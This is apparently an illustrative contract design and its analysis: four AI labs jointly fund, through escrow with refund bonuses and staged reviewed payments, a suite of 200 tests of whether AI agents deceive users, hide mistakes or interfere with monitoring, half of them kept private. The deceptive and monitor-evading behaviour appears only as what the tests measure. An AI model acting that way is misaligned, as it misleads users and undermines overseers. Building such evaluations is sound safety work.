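1. The organizer will build 200 tests of whether AI agents deceive users, hide mistakes or interfere with monitoring, along with software to run them. It will publish the software and 100 of the tests. An independent custodian will keep the other 100 private.
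2. The price is $12 million. This covers $8.5 million for building the suite, $0.5 million for outside review and $3 million for two years of upkeep.
3. The contributors are Labs A, B, C and D. Each pledges by depositing $3 million with an escrow agent, a neutral party that holds the money and pays it out under these terms.
4. The campaign opens on March 1, 2027, and closes on May 31. It succeeds only if all four deposits arrive. Otherwise, the agent returns every deposit within ten days.
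5. Before the campaign opens, a foundation deposits $1.8 million for refund bonuses. If the campaign fails, each lab that paid by April 15 receives $0.6 million. The foundation gets back whatever is left.
6. If the campaign fails, the organizer will not build the suite or try again for two years, and the foundation will not pay for it during that time.
7. If the campaign succeeds, the agent pays the organizer $2.5 million on June 1, 2027. It pays $3 million when the software and the first 50 tests pass review, and another $3 million when the complete suite passes. The organizer must submit the first part by September 30, 2027, and the rest by January 31, 2028.
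8. The reviewers must have no recent, current or planned work with the organizer or any of the labs. They draw 20 of the first 50 tests at random, and later 50 of the full 200. Six reviewers examine each test. The work passes if they find serious flaws in no more than one of the 20 tests and no more than two of the 50. Two outside teams must also be able to install the software and reproduce the organizer's results.
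9. The organizer will publish an audit trail with the suite, leaving out anything that would reveal the private tests.
10. If the first part fails review, the contract ends. If the complete suite fails, the organizer has 60 days to repair it, and the reviewers then draw a new sample. After a second failure, the contract ends. In either case, the agent divides the unspent money equally among the labs.
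11. Anyone may use, change and share the software and the public tests under an open-source license, including whatever the organizer has finished if the contract ends early.
12. The labs will not train models on any of the tests or keep copies of the private ones. The custodian will test each lab's unreleased models on request. It will also test any developer's public models and publish the scores.
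13. For two years after the suite passes review, the organizer receives $1.5 million a year. It will spend $0.5 million on repairs and $1 million on replacing 50 private tests, and it will publish the tests it replaces.
14. A year before the upkeep money runs out, the organizer will offer a two-year renewal for another $3 million. The renewal takes effect if at least three labs sign, and those that sign share the cost equally. A lab that does not sign will have to pay a fee for each test of an unreleased model.

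The threshold requires all four labs to contribute, so none can rely on the others to cover its share. The organizer can therefore safely announce each deposit when it arrives.

Visible deposits may also reassure people who want to cooperate only if others do. Cason and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 laboratory studies in which 62% of participants behaved this way. The early deadline gives the labs a reason to finish their legal reviews in the first half of the campaign, which leaves time to deal with objections. The contract sets the bonus at 20% of each pledge because a 10% bonus led to a lower success rate in the experiments with students.

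The reviewers' sample is large enough to catch a bad suite. The suite would pass about 95% of the time if 2% of the 200 tests had serious flaws, but only about 8% if 10% did. A suite as faulty as SWE-Bench Pro would almost never pass. These estimates assume that reviewers recognize every flaw, which is optimistic. If each assessment took four hours at $150 an hour, all three rounds of review would cost $432,000.

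### Where the money goes

If everything goes well, the foundation gets its $1.8 million back on June 1 and the labs' money moves as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Date | To the organizer | To reviewers | Left in escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2027, after four deposits | 0 | 0 | 12.00 |
| June 1, 2027 | 2.50 | 0 | 9.50 |
| Autumn 2027, first part passes | 3.00 | 0.07 | 6.43 |
| Early 2028, complete suite passes | 3.00 | 0.18 | 3.25 |
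| The next two years, upkeep | 3.00 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last $0.25 million would be available because the complete suite passed without a second review. The labs could put it toward the renewal.

The next table compares this result with four kinds of failure, again in millions of dollars and leaving out interest and legal costs.

| Outcome | Cash gain or loss for each lab that paid | Cost to the foundation |
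|---|---|---|
| The campaign and the suite both succeed | −3.00 | 0 |
| One lab refuses and the other three paid early | +0.60 | 1.80 |
| One lab refuses, two paid early and one paid late | +0.60 if early, 0 if late | 1.20 |
| The first part fails review | −0.64 | 0 |
| The complete suite fails review twice | −1.48 | 0 |

As in the earlier example, a lab that pays early gains $2 million if the suite succeeds and up to $0.6 million if the campaign fails, while a lab that refuses gains nothing. Paying early is therefore each lab's best choice, as long as it trusts the organizer to deliver.

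Staged payments help with that trust. Suppose the first part has a 10% chance of failing review and the complete suite has a 10% chance of failing twice. If the other three labs pay, a lab that joins them would gain about $1.4 million on average, even if it gets no value from an unfinished suite. If the organizer received all the money at the start and kept it after a failure, the average gain would be only $1 million.

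The foundation risks much less than the price of the suite. If a third of such campaigns failed, as they did among students who could earn early bonuses, the foundation would lose at most $0.6 million per campaign on average. It would also have to keep its promise not to pay for the suite after a campaign failed, which might be hard if three labs had already put down $9 million and only one had refused.

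The renewal needs only three labs, so a lab that dislikes its test results cannot end the project alone. If all four sign, each pays $0.75 million for two years. If one leaves, the others pay $1 million each, and the departing lab has to buy tests of its unreleased models separately. If two leave, the upkeep money runs out in early 2030. Anyone could keep using the software and the public tests, but nobody would be paid to replace the private tests as models outgrew them.
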